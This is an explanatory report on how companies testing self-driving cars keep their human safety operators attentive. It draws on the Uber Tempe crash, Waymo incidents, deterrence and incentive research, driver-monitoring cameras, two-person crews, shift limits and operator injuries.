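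Miller complained about infractions in general, which is compatible with nine dismissals for phone use. Most of what he saw was probably minor offences. He wrote that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. That would be about 14 cases in a month, while the NTSB lists only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over a year and a half. Miller may have been counting small knocks and damage from manual driving, such as kerb strikes, for which the written policy prescribed retraining anyway.

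Other operators found Uber harsh. Ryan Kelley, a former Uber operator in Pittsburgh, told CityLab that the company dismissed him for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputes. That resembles a level 2 infraction, and a first offence might have led only to retraining. An earlier infraction within 90 days would explain his dismissal. If he had none, Uber treated him more severely than nine people it had caught using phones.

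It can be reasonable to retrain someone who breaks a phone ban instead of firing them. Touching a phone at a red light is less dangerous than watching a show at 40 mph, and colleagues may hesitate to report each other if every report gets somebody fired. Uber's managers may well have considered such differences, but the written rule didn't mention them. Operators who saw one colleague fired and another sent for training would have struggled to predict what would happen to them, though this doesn't show that a more predictable penalty would have kept their eyes on the road.

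### Lapses that do no harm

An operator who isn't caught looking away might still learn from a scare. Early in Uber's testing, scares must have been frequent, because anyone who looked away for long would soon have had to grab the wheel. During one week in March 2017, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions on a loop in Tempe, according to company data that CityLab cited.

A year later, according to the operator whom Uber had fired for phone use, an hour or two could pass without a takeover on the loop where Herzberg died. By his own count, he had driven at least 30,000 miles in autonomous mode. He said he would start to think he could take his eyes off the road because the car would react if anything happened. One man's recollection isn't directly comparable to the earlier fleet average, but together they suggest a large change in what operators experienced.

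Operators could draw a similar lesson from the fleet's crash record. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber's cars hit something in only two incidents that began in autonomous mode. In one, a car struck a bent bollard leaning into its lane. In the other, a car struck a parked car after the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. The fleet had covered two million miles by December 2017. Most operators had presumably never seen a colleague's inattention hurt anyone.

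A rough calculation shows how long an inattentive operator could go without a warning. Suppose the ADS makes one error per 1,000 miles that requires a takeover, and that these errors occur independently of where the operator is looking. An 11.2-mile lap then has about a 1.1% chance of containing an error. If the operator looks down 34% of the time, an error happens while she is looking down about once in 260 laps. Under these invented but plausible assumptions, Vasquez had about a 76% chance of completing her 73 laps without this happening, and in many cases where it did happen, she would still have had time to look up and brake.

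Ian Bennett, who operated Uber's cars in Pittsburgh from 2016 to 2017, said in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that it was hard to stay fully vigilant when "nothing crazy happens with the car for months".

### An operator asleep at Waymo

Three months after Herzberg's death, a Waymo operator fell asleep alone in a self-driving minivan on a freeway in Mountain View, California. Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* relays the details from The Information. He had been on the road for about an hour. In his sleep he touched the accelerator, which switched off the ADS, leaving nobody driving. A bell signalled that the car was in manual mode and a second alert sounded, but he responded to neither. He woke when the minivan hit the median, then turned around and headed back to the office.

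The crash hurt nobody and involved no other vehicle. Waymo reported moderate damage to a tyre and the bumper. The operator no longer works at Waymo, though Quartz doesn't report whether the company fired him or he quit. Waymo also began putting two operators in each car on night shifts.

Waymo's response went beyond the individual operator, which makes sense when the cause is sleep. An operator who dozes off hasn't chosen to break a rule at that moment, although he may have known he was too tired to start the shift.

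At a company meeting after the crash, someone asked whether operators were spending too long on the road and was told they could take a break whenever they needed one. Uber also told CityLab that operators could rest for 10 to 15 minutes as often as necessary without consequences. But Kelley remembered some of his managers pressing him to skip breaks and cover more distance. Even a sincere offer of breaks relies on operators noticing in time that they are drowsy and asking to stop.

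The Waymo crash became public because two people who knew about it talked to a reporter. If the minivan had drifted back into its lane, there would have been no damage and much less to report. The cases that reach the press are therefore a poor guide to how often operators fall asleep or look away, at Waymo or elsewhere. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) expressed continuing concern about safety culture at the many other companies running similar tests.

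### What Uber changed

The outside consultants who reviewed Uber after the crash recommended periodic, unannounced checks on operators. Uber went further when it resumed testing in December 2018. Its new cameras sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. They also sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act. Previously, a manager had to wait for a colleague to complain before looking at a recording.

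Uber also began teaching operators the consequences of each type of infraction. Any employee could now report a safety concern and ask the company to suspend testing. The internal audit recommended performance measures that covered attentiveness and rewarded safe behaviour, neither of which the 2017 bonus criteria mentioned.

When the NTSB completed its report in November 2019, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. A supervisor could probably review every alert from an operation that small. Forty cars working three overlapping shifts, as in Tempe, would have produced many more alerts, and managers might have gone back to reviewing only some of them. Uber told investigators it used the system as a coaching tool, which suggests an operator's first few alerts would lead to a conversation rather than dismissal.

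## Do rewards, penalties and feedback keep operators attentive?

After the Tempe crash, Uber shifted from rare checks and the threat of dismissal towards frequent checks and coaching. Nobody appears to have published a trial of that change, or of any reward or penalty, with operators of self-driving test vehicles. The closest evidence comes from criminology, laboratory research on attention, and studies of insured motorists, truck fleets and airport baggage screening. It mostly supports frequent checks followed by a prompt, modest response, at least for distractions that people choose.

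### The arithmetic of looking away

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person forgoes a distraction when

benefit of the distraction < chance of detection × penalty

Durlauf and Nagin use the same product in a model of crime, where the penalty is the length of a prison sentence.

Suppose that an operator would pay $20 to watch a show during a dull shift, and that losing the job would cost them $5,000 in wages while they looked for another. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that a manager who checks a shift always notices the show.

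| | Chance that a manager checks the shift | Cost to the operator if the manager does | Expected cost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare review, then dismissal | 1 in 500 | $5,000 | $10 |
| Frequent review, then a small, prompt response | 1 in 4 | $100 | $25 |

The operator watches the show under the first policy but not under the second. The $100 penalty in the second might be a lost bonus and an awkward conversation the next morning. If managers fire only half the people they catch, as Uber did, the expected cost of the first policy falls to about $5.

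In theory, the company could get the same result by making dismissal more painful, since a $12,500 penalty with a 1 in 500 chance of being imposed also has an expected cost of $25. But operators don't know the odds and have to estimate them from experience. Under rare review, someone who watched a show on all 250 shifts in a year would have a 61% chance of getting away with it. Under frequent review, the chance of getting away with it for ten shifts is about 6%. Operators would soon learn that managers enforce the rule under frequent review, while most rule-breakers under rare review would conclude that they don't.

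The formula also leaves out the operator's wish not to hurt anyone. For most people that probably matters more than $100, but how strongly it motivates them also depends on their estimate of the risk, and months of good automated driving lower that estimate.

The model does not apply to involuntary lapses. An operator whose mind wanders or who dozes off hasn't weighed a benefit against a penalty, so a larger penalty can only affect earlier decisions, such as whether to sleep before a night shift or leave the phone in a locker. A larger penalty may even do harm if a drowsy operator thinks that asking to stop will count against them.

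Researchers have found a similar limit with crime. People are easier to deter from crimes they plan than from crimes connected with addiction or sudden emotion, according to a guide from the Minnesota House of Representatives. Starting a show before leaving the garage is planned, so it should be among the easiest distractions to deter.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long compared how the likelihood and severity of punishment affect behaviour. In a review of the literature, Tyler (2024) ranks likelihood as the most important influence, followed by speed and then severity. He also notes that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules. Nagin is more specific in *Deterrence*, writing that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice gives policymakers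 the same advice in *Five Things About Deterrence*, but it draws on Nagin's work and so adds little independent support.

All of this is about crime, but workplaces differ in ways that mostly strengthen the case for certainty. A test company can film every operator and check a few minutes of the footage each week, so it can raise the chance of detection far more cheaply than the police, who can't watch most offences as they happen.

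The research doesn't show that companies should stop dismissing operators. Dismissal also takes an unsafe operator out of the seat, which is worth doing whether or not it deters others. The research also doesn't show that detection works without consequences. An operator who minded neither the conversation nor the lost bonus would have no reason to change.

### Paying people to concentrate

In laboratory studies, money usually makes people more attentive overall but often doesn't stop their attention from declining over time. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) used a ten-minute task in which photographs faded into one another about every 0.8 seconds. Participants pressed a button for city scenes, which made up 90% of the pictures, but not for mountains.

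In the group's earlier experiments with this task, some participants had no reward, while others could earn money or shorten the task by doing well. Rewarded participants were more accurate and consistent. However, everyone got worse over the ten minutes, and the researchers found no significant difference in how fast rewarded and unrewarded participants declined.

One explanation was that small, steady payments motivate people less as the task goes on, because less money remains to be won. To test this, the researchers gave 36 young adults $18 at the start of each of two versions of the task. In one version, participants lost 25 cents for each mistaken press. In the other, they lost the whole $18 if they pressed for a single marked mountain. The researchers told them this mountain could appear at any time, but it always appeared after ten minutes.

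People were more accurate overall in both versions than in the earlier unpaid task, and payment accounted for 13% to 28% of the variation in accuracy. Their accuracy still declined over time as usual with the 25-cent losses, but it declined less when they faced the large loss, particularly among people who had already done the 25-cent version.

A safety operator faces something like the large loss, since missing one pedestrian could cost a life and the operator's job. But the participants knew that the marked mountain would appear within minutes, while an operator on a familiar route has good reason to think that nothing will go wrong that day. The experiment also had only 18 participants for each task order, so its finding about the decline needs replicating before anyone bases a pay scheme on it.

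Some lost attention seems recoverable. Esterman and colleagues describe an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which people's performance fell over two hours, then recovered when the researchers offered a reward. This suggests that the participants hadn't simply lost the ability to concentrate. The experiment doesn't show how often an employer could get the same effect, or whether the improvement would last for the rest of a shift.

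The form of payment may also matter. *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* describes an experiment in which 30 students watched for about 80 targets in each ten-minute run. The threat of losing money motivated more effort than the chance of earning it. A company could similarly pay operators a bonus in advance and take some back for inattention. However, operators might well resent this, and they would see far fewer targets than the students did.

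Phone use fits the deterrence model better, and the best evidence on it comes from a much larger trial. In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) followed 2,020 American customers of the insurer Progressive for seven weeks in 2019. An app measured how long they handled their phones while driving, and the median at the start was 216 seconds per hour.

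The researchers randomly assigned the drivers to six groups. A control group received neither feedback nor money. Another group received weekly messages comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers, and a third group could earn up to $50 at the end. The other three groups received the messages and could also earn money, up to $50 at the end in one group, up to $7.15 each week in another, and up to $14.29 each week in the last.

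Feedback alone had no detectable effect, and neither did the delayed $50 alone. The groups that received both feedback and money reduced their handheld phone use by 15% to 21% compared with the control group, probably because drivers could see from the messages how they were doing and had a financial reason to care. Doubling the weekly payment worked no better than the smaller amount.

A 21% reduction would still be too little for a test company, because a driver who started at the median would still handle a phone for nearly three minutes an hour. The drivers in the study were volunteers, about 12% of the customers invited, and they weren't at risk of being fired. The researchers point out that phone use at the wheel is often an unconscious habit, so even this distraction isn't entirely a choice.

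### Coaching truck drivers

Truck drivers are more like safety operators, because they drive for a living and mostly work out of their managers' sight. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech tested a camera and coaching programme at two trucking companies for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's report *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010).

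Each truck had a recorder with one camera facing the road and one facing the driver. A hard manoeuvre, such as sharp braking, made it save 12 seconds of video. For four weeks the recorder ran without feedback. For the next 13 weeks, a light on the device flashed whenever it saved an event, and safety managers could watch the clips and coach drivers. The recommended coaching session was positive in tone, with the manager and driver watching the video together, identifying the cause and discussing how to prevent a repeat.

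| | Long-haul company | Local company |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who completed the study | 36 | 41 |
| Events per 10,000 miles before feedback | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Events per 10,000 miles with feedback | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Reduction in all events | 38% | 52% |
| Reduction in severe events | 59%, not significant | 44%, not significant |

The trial had no control group, so something else, such as the season or the traffic, could have caused part of the improvement. There were also too few severe events (16 at one company and 28 at the other over the whole study) to tell whether the reductions in them were real.

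The local company had the larger reduction, although it barely followed the coaching method. Only one of the 14 drivers there who returned a questionnaire had watched the video with a manager. Feedback was usually a general message to all the drivers, such as a reminder about seat belts. Hickman and Hanowski thought that these messages, and the drivers' knowledge that someone was monitoring them, had been enough to produce the reduction.

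They nevertheless credited the long-haul company's coaching with a powerful effect. Events fell by 42% among drivers there who had watched a video with a manager, and by 34% among those who hadn't. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but the gap between the two is small and the groups had 13 and 23 drivers. The trial is therefore better evidence for monitoring with some feedback than for coaching in particular.

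A later study, *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), provides stronger evidence for coaching. It followed 315 vehicles from a delivery company and an oil and gas services company at 20 sites for about two years, with a control group. At some sites, drivers first had only a warning light that flashed after harsh manoeuvres, then the light plus coaching with videos. Other sites used the reverse order.

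With coaching and lights, the odds that a sampled clip showed seriously risky driving were 48% lower than the control group's trend would have predicted. With lights alone, they were 14% lower, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The advantage persisted in a final period after feedback stopped. One of the two companies did not assign its sites at random, so some of the difference may reflect the sites, but this is the best field evidence that a conversation with a supervisor adds something to an automatic signal.

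Responding quickly seems to help too, as Tyler's ranking would suggest. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), Virginia Tech researchers reported better results when managers coached truck drivers within a week of an event.

#### What a camera might miss in a self-driving car

Drivers adapt to what a monitoring system measures. Bell and colleagues explain that drivers learned to "drive softer", which triggered the cameras less often, and that a driver could do this while still using a phone. They also cite an ambulance study whose researchers suspected that crews had fastened their seat belts behind their backs to satisfy a sensor. In Bell's own study, the camera view was blocked in 16% of the sampled clips, though not necessarily on purpose.

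This problem would be worse in a self-driving test car. The truck recorders saved video when the driver braked or swerved hard, but in a test car the ADS does most of the braking and swerving. An operator could watch a show during an hour of smooth driving without triggering a clip. A company that copied the truck programmes would need to choose clips at random or by where the operator was looking. It would also need to keep the part that worked, in which a supervisor discussed a recent recording with the driver.

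### Fake weapons in real luggage

Baggage screeners, much like safety operators, spend their shifts looking for something that almost never appears. Many airports use threat image projection, in which the machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener then sees a message showing whether they found or missed it, according to Hofer and Schwaninger in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

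According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the fake images make threats seem less rare, give screeners feedback that real threats are too infrequent to provide, and let managers measure each screener's performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle on 102 students, who searched for a letter T among L-like shapes. In the control condition, a T appeared in 10% of 250 displays, and nobody told the students whether they had found it. In the other condition, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, scattered through the session for some students and grouped in one block for others. Both arrangements significantly improved detection of the real targets.

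In later experiments in the series, students who had to search for both T and O benefited most on the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. The benefit also seemed to come more from making targets feel common than from the feedback. Making targets feel common takes many fake ones. Spreading 50 extra targets through the session raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Real threats are far rarer to begin with, at well below 1% of bags according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

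Becker and colleagues also cite a study by Miyazaki in which filming people while they searched improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. This may limit how much cameras help companies, because an operator who knows a manager may watch the recording could try harder and still not expect a pedestrian.

Test companies can't easily copy airports' use of fake threats, because an operator who is fooled by a fake pedestrian may brake hard in traffic, whereas a fooled screener loses only a few seconds. Having operators acknowledge a light would be safer, but Becker's results suggest that it would mostly train them to notice lights. Placing unusual signs along the test route for operators to report might be a harmless alternative, and would at least reward scanning the kerb. Nobody seems to have tried this with safety operators.

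### Incentives that pull the other way

A company that rewards attention may give operators a stronger incentive to do something else. The most obvious danger is praising them for making few takeovers, since each takeover can look like a failure of the product. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains why this would be a mistake. Only a tiny fraction of Waymo's disengagements were related to safety, but in some cases an operator had steered or braked to avoid a possible collision. Such cautious takeovers make testing safer, even when the car might have handled the situation without help.

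The documented pressure on operators is fairly mild, such as the developer's preference for keeping the Oxfordshire minibus in autonomous mode. Uber tracked the distance its cars drove between interventions, though it told CityLab that this did not measure the overall safety of its testing. No public account shows Uber paying or punishing operators according to how often they took over. Some operators may plausibly have waited a moment longer because they knew about the figure, but this is conjecture.

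Rewarding a high number of takeovers would be no better, because operators could raise their score by braking unnecessarily. A supervisor can avoid both problems by reviewing a sample of takeovers and of moments when the operator might have taken over but didn't. For each one, the supervisor judges whether the decision was reasonable given what the operator could see.

Pressure to accumulate miles is better documented. According to CityLab, Uber never gave operators mileage goals, but Ryan Kelley, the former Pittsburgh operator, said some managers pressed him to cover more miles. Kelley was bitter about his dismissal, so his word alone would not be enough, but leaked company documents make his account more believable. They show that Uber had switched much of its fleet from carrying passengers to accumulating miles and data. The fleet's second million autonomous miles took only about three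 months. Nothing links mileage pressure to Vasquez's conduct on the night of the crash.

Fear of admitting a lapse is harder to document, because a lapse that an operator successfully hides leaves no record. Uber's written penalty for phone use was dismissal, and the company has not published how many operators reported their own use under that rule. Kelley also told CityLab that, hours into a night shift, he sometimes didn't trust himself in the car. A manager needs to hear that during the shift, but there is no record of whether he told one.

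Insecure work could add to this fear. An agency worker paid only for hours in the car might drive while tired to avoid losing a shift, or keep quiet about a near miss before a contract renewal. No public case shows a safety operator doing either. Non-disclosure agreements are a documented obstacle, at least to public warnings. The former Tempe operator spoke to CityLab only on condition of anonymity because he had signed one.

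### Should operators be able to admit a lapse?

Safety specialists, including the psychologist James Reason, have proposed a "just culture" to deal with this fear. Under this approach, an organisation punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes, so that people will report their mistakes. It judges people by what they did and knew, regardless of the outcome.

American aviation has worked this way for decades. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

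In a just culture, a safety operator who nodded off after asking for a break would have made an honest lapse, and the company should review its shifts. Long glances at the tablet would call for coaching. Watching a show would be reckless, even on an empty road. A just culture would be stricter than many workplaces about harmless violations, because the response doesn't depend on whether someone gets hurt.

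The main argument for not punishing operators who report their own lapses is that the company learns things it could not find out otherwise. A camera can record an operator looking straight ahead, but only the operator can say that their mind was elsewhere, or that they expected the car to brake and nearly took over too late. Such reports would help the company decide how long shifts should be and which junctions need more caution. The lapses are also involuntary, so punishment can't deter them.

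The objection to leniency is that it weakens deterrence. An operator caught with a phone could call it a momentary lapse, or could rush to confess before a manager watched the recording. Managers might also stretch the definition of an honest mistake for operators they like. Uber's managers were inconsistent about phone use even under a much simpler rule.

A company can partly answer the objection by making protection depend on the type of act, so that an operator who admits to watching a show on a phone gets no immunity. It can also check the operator's account against the video and the tablet's log. It should write down which acts are protected before a case arises and have someone outside the operator's chain of command apply the rule.

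Whether a lighter penalty would deter operators depends on how much more their colleagues would report. In the earlier example, dismissal cost the operator $5,000 and had a 1 in 500 chance of happening. Suppose the company replaced it with a $500 penalty for a first offence, and colleagues who had kept quiet to protect each other's jobs began to report. If the chance of detection rose to 1 in 50, the expected cost would still be $10, and the research on certainty suggests that the new policy would deter people better. If reporting barely changed, the critics would be right, because the smaller penalty would weaken deterrence without making detection much more likely.

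A company with a few hundred operators could test which reporting and coaching rules keep them attentive. It could randomly assign teams to different rules, then compare how often operators were looking away in randomly sampled video frames. The company would already have the cameras, and it would not have to wait for a crash to get a result.

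## Do cameras, a second operator and shorter shifts help?

A driver monitoring system estimates from camera images whether the operator is attentive and can sound an alert within seconds when they don't seem to be, whereas a supervisor who reviews recordings can correct them the next day. Companies can also put a second person in the car or shorten the time anyone spends watching. An independent emergency brake can slow the car even when nobody is paying attention.

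### From a face to a chime

A typical system films the operator with an infrared camera, which works in the dark and often through sunglasses. In each frame, software finds the head and then landmarks on the face, such as the jaw and the corners of the eyes. It fits a standard three-dimensional model of a face to those landmarks to calculate which way the head is turned. Systems that also track the pupils can estimate the operator's line of sight.

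The software checks whether the operator is looking at the area it counts as the road, and starts a timer when they look elsewhere. If the timer reaches a set limit, the system sounds an alert. To detect drowsiness, it can also measure how much of the time the eyes are closed. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the share of a recent period during which the eyelids cover most of the pupil. A high value can set off an alert even when the operator's head faces forward.

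Cameras are popular partly because the alternatives have drawbacks. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes sensors that record heartbeat or brain activity as effective but expensive and intrusive, with readings that vary between people. Software can also look for inattention in a driver's steering and braking, but in a self-driving car the ADS steers and brakes.

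A camera alert's usefulness depends heavily on how long an operator can look away before it sounds. Uber's post-crash cameras, made by Nauto, chimed after "several seconds". In Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez began her last downward glance six seconds before impact. The NTSB's estimate implies that an operator had to be braking fully by two seconds before impact to stop short of Elaine Herzberg. A two-second timer would have left Vasquez two seconds to look up, understand what she saw and brake, a three-second timer one second, and a four-second timer none. But a two-second timer also sounds during some ordinary checks of a mirror or tablet, and operators may learn to ignore an alert that is usually wrong.

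A monitor would probably have helped more earlier in the trip. In about the last three minutes, seven of Vasquez's 23 downward glances lasted at least three seconds, so a three-second timer would have sounded repeatedly before Herzberg came into view. A supervisor who received those alerts could have told her to stop. The other 16 glances would not have set off the timer, which is a reason for the software to also add up short glances over a minute or two.

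None of these measures detects an operator who faces the road while thinking about something else, or one who sees a hazard and expects the car to deal with it.

### Seven people and 25 laps in Sydney

Gerling Konrad and colleagues tried to measure more directly what an operator notices. Their software compared the direction of the operator's head with the positions of the vehicles and pedestrians around the car. Seven people took turns as safety operator for a total of 25 laps of an urban route in Sydney. The researchers focused on a T-junction where the car turned into a busy street, so the operator had to check both sides.

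The software considered objects up to 15 metres ahead of the car and 10 metres to either side. An object counted fully if it lay in a 10-degree-wide region around the direction the operator was facing, and half if it lay in a further 5-degree region representing peripheral vision.

K-means clustering, which groups similar cases without labeled examples, then sorted the laps into "regular" and "low" attention. Operators faced roughly 30% to 60% of the detected vehicles on regular laps. On low-attention laps where nearly all the detected objects were vehicles, they faced no more than 20%.

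| Lap | Operators | Low-attention laps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 to 7 | 1 | 3 of 4 |

Gerling Konrad and colleagues attribute the drop in attention after the first lap to growing confidence in the vehicle, and connect it with automation complacency. Familiarity with the route may also explain the drop, since people look around more on a road they haven't seen before, and the study had no comparison group driving the same laps by hand. Attention did not fall further between the second and third laps. One operator drove seven laps and accounts for five of the ten low-attention results.

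The study gives no accuracy figure, because the researchers had no independent measure of each operator's attention to check the software's results against. K-means would have divided the laps into two groups even if all seven operators had been watching carefully. On one lap, the only "pedestrian" detected was probably a sensor error, and the operator scored 100% for facing it.

The method is poorly suited to detecting phone use because it measured only how far the head turned left or right, and did not track the eyes or use the head's tilt. An operator who bent straight down over a phone would register as facing forward. The 15-metre range also suits slow streets better than fast ones, since a car at 44 mph covers that distance in about three-quarters of a second.

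The score also depends on what the car's own sensors detect. If they miss a pedestrian, the operator's score doesn't drop for missing the pedestrian too, although this is when the operator is most needed. Parked cars and people on the pavement counted as much as someone stepping into the road, which the researchers hope to fix by adding maps.

The researchers processed the data after the drives, so the experiment did not test whether an alert would regain an operator's attention. The system is also not designed to detect drowsiness. It may be more useful for reviewing a route than for judging a person. A company could use it to find a junction where many operators have stopped checking the side street, then watch the video to see why.

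### One person or two

Uber dropped the co-pilot in autumn 2017 to put more cars on the road, and relied on a new tablet to make the job manageable for one operator. The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified the task, but concluded that removing the second person had increased the demands on the remaining operator and taken away a safeguard.

Uber's roster suggests that the company could have crewed a large part of its fleet in pairs with the staff it already had. According to the shift table in the NTSB's operations file, three of the ten Tempe teams were on duty at 9:58 p.m. on a Sunday. If the teams were equal in size, about 76 operators were on duty for 40 cars, nearly enough for two in each car before breaks and absences. The estimate is rough because actual hours could differ from the table. Vasquez's shift that night began at 7:30 p.m., although her team's official start was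 4 p.m.

When Uber brought back the second operator in December 2018, the job included monitoring the road as well as tagging events. That is an improvement, though the second operator isn't watching the road while typing a note.

A co-pilot is most useful against problems that last for minutes. The show on Vasquez's phone was playing throughout her 39 minutes on public roads, and a co-pilot would have had that time to notice it and object. Many operators wouldn't start a show with a co-pilot beside them. A co-pilot can also see that the operator is falling asleep, suggest a break and take over the tagging.

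A co-pilot helps less when a hazard appears suddenly. The co-pilot has to notice it, decide that the operator hasn't, and say something. Then the operator has to understand the warning and brake. A second brake pedal, like a driving instructor's, would save some of that time, but the crew would have to agree on who uses it and when.

A colleague can also make the operator less attentive. Conversation may keep a bored operator awake, but it can draw their eyes and thoughts away from the road. Each person may assume the other is watching, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

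An operator who relaxes because a co-pilot is present could cancel the co-pilot's benefit. Suppose an operator working alone misses 1 in 50 of the ADS's errors, and a co-pilot catches half of those in time. The pair then misses 1 in 100. But if the operator relaxes enough to miss 1 in 25, the pair misses 1 in 50, the same as the operator alone. The co-pilot may also catch fewer than half, because two people who know a route well are likely to trust the car at the same corners.

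The evidence from actual programmes consists mostly of decisions and opinions, which don't show how many hazards a pair of operators would miss. Waymo put two people in each car on night shifts after an operator fell asleep. Most of the Oxfordshire minibus operators felt after several weeks that they could manage without a colleague.

Uber was in a good position to find out whether a second operator helped. Its records of phone violations ran from April 2017 to February 2018, covering months with and without two-person crews. Comparing the totals could mislead, however, because co-pilots could also report violations, so a fall in reports after they left might only mean that fewer people were there to make them. A manager could avoid this problem by taking a random sample of video from both periods and measuring how often the person in the driver's seat looked away.

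A camera with an alert can replace some of what a co-pilot does. A co-pilot can get bored or cover for a friend, while the camera's reports go straight to a supervisor. But a camera pointed at the operator can't detect hazards on the road, such as a child standing behind a parked van. Uber adopted both measures after the crash, and the NTSB said they began to address the weaknesses in the company's oversight.

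### Hours in the driver's seat

| | Longest stretch without a break | Most driving allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, at the time of the crash | 4.5 hours, then 20 to 40 minutes off | 10 hours, after 8 hours off duty |
| Uber, from December 2018 | 2 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
| Usual practice in 2018, according to Axios | About 2 hours | Not given |

Uber's earlier policy also recommended a break of up to 20 minutes every 2.5 hours, and barred anyone from driving after 15 hours on duty. The limits of 10, 8 and 15 hours match the federal rules for American bus drivers. Those rules are meant to prevent exhaustion in people who are driving, so they don't address how quickly a person gets worse at watching a machine.

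In laboratory experiments, Mackworth's participants missed noticeably more signals after the first half hour, and Parasuraman's volunteers began to neglect reliable software after about 20 minutes. Uber's old limit allowed operators to work for four and a half hours without a break, and the new one still allows two hours.

This doesn't prove that two hours is too long. A city street holds attention better than a dial, and each extra break reduces testing time. A company with monitoring cameras could check this on its own routes by plotting how often operators look away against the minutes since their last break. If operators look away much more often after 40 minutes, a break at two hours comes too late. It should plot night shifts separately, because the same two hours are probably harder late at night. Three of Uber's ten Tempe teams finished at 2:30 a.m. or later. Gerling Konrad and colleagues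 cite a 2021 study that, according to its title, found that supervising a self-driving vehicle "unmasks latent sleepiness" compared with driving by hand.

Two operators who swap seats every two hours can cover an eight-hour shift without either exceeding the four-hour limit. An operator working alone would have to bring the car back halfway through the shift or meet a replacement. But swapping seats gives only a partial rest if the job in the passenger seat also includes watching the road.

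Shorter stretches probably wouldn't have helped Vasquez much. She drove for about seven hours a week on average, in a 40-hour job. Spread over four shifts, that is less than two hours a shift, although she may have driven for much longer on some days. On the night of the crash she had been driving for about 45 minutes, including the time in Uber's garage. Her longest glance away from the road came about 15 minutes after she reached the public road. Neither limit would have required a break before then.

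Limits on working hours also ignore what people do before a shift. On the day of the crash, Vasquez had travelled to Tucson, 109 miles away, and back before starting work. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired, but Uber's limits would have let her work even if she had been. Supervisors have to ask operators whether they are tired, and operators have to feel they can answer honestly without losing pay.

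### When the test car injures its operator

Test operators can be injured even when nothing hits the car. In August 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch published an analysis of injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The reports covered Waymo and Zoox operators in 2024 and 2025 and described sprains, back pain and whiplash, mostly from sudden braking or swerving.

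Reported injury totals differ slightly. Richman gives at least 24, while Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* gives "upwards of 20". Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) lists 16 injuries among Waymo's driving contractors and up to eight at Zoox, or at most 24 in total. "About two dozen" is therefore the safest description.

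Waymo's testers work for Transdev, a transport company, and the injury reports came from Transdev, so a search limited to Waymo's own reports could miss them. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* says Transdev reported 11 injuries for 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. If all 16 contractor injuries were Transdev's, the other five happened in 2024. That would fit Gizmodo's statement that injuries rose as the companies expanded into new cities and drove more test miles.

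One Waymo operator in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for an unexplained reason. In at least two other incidents involving Waymo's testers, the car braked hard without a clear cause. Some of the Waymo incidents happened in service depots, Gizmodo reports. Zoox operators described repeated sudden stops, some of them for road debris that didn't exist. Others followed what Zoox calls a "nogo" event, in which an internal fault shuts down the ADS. Current operators told TechCrunch that Zoox's test cars, which are modified Toyota Highlanders, were still braking too hard in July 2026, according to Richman.

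Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said that it takes worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the number of injuries was minimal compared with its millions of test miles.

Measuring a workplace risk per mile makes it look small. Someone who drives for 2,000 hours a year at an average of 25 mph covers 50,000 miles, so a million miles is 20 years of full-time work for one person. One injury per million miles would mean five injuries a year for every 100 full-time operators, which is a lot for a job that is mainly sitting and watching. The companies could measure the risk better by publishing injuries per hour worked and the number of operators in the cars, since the same stop can hurt two people.

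False braking may also affect what operators learn to expect. Seeing the system make mistakes should help against complacency, but a car that brakes too readily is poor preparation for one that fails to brake.

### A brake that doesn't wait for the operator

These injuries make Uber's worry about false alarms in 2018 easier to understand. Sudden stops can also endanger people outside the car. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024 after its vehicles braked suddenly and two motorcycles ran into the back of them. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents in Uber's records before Tempe, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the totals don't show how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

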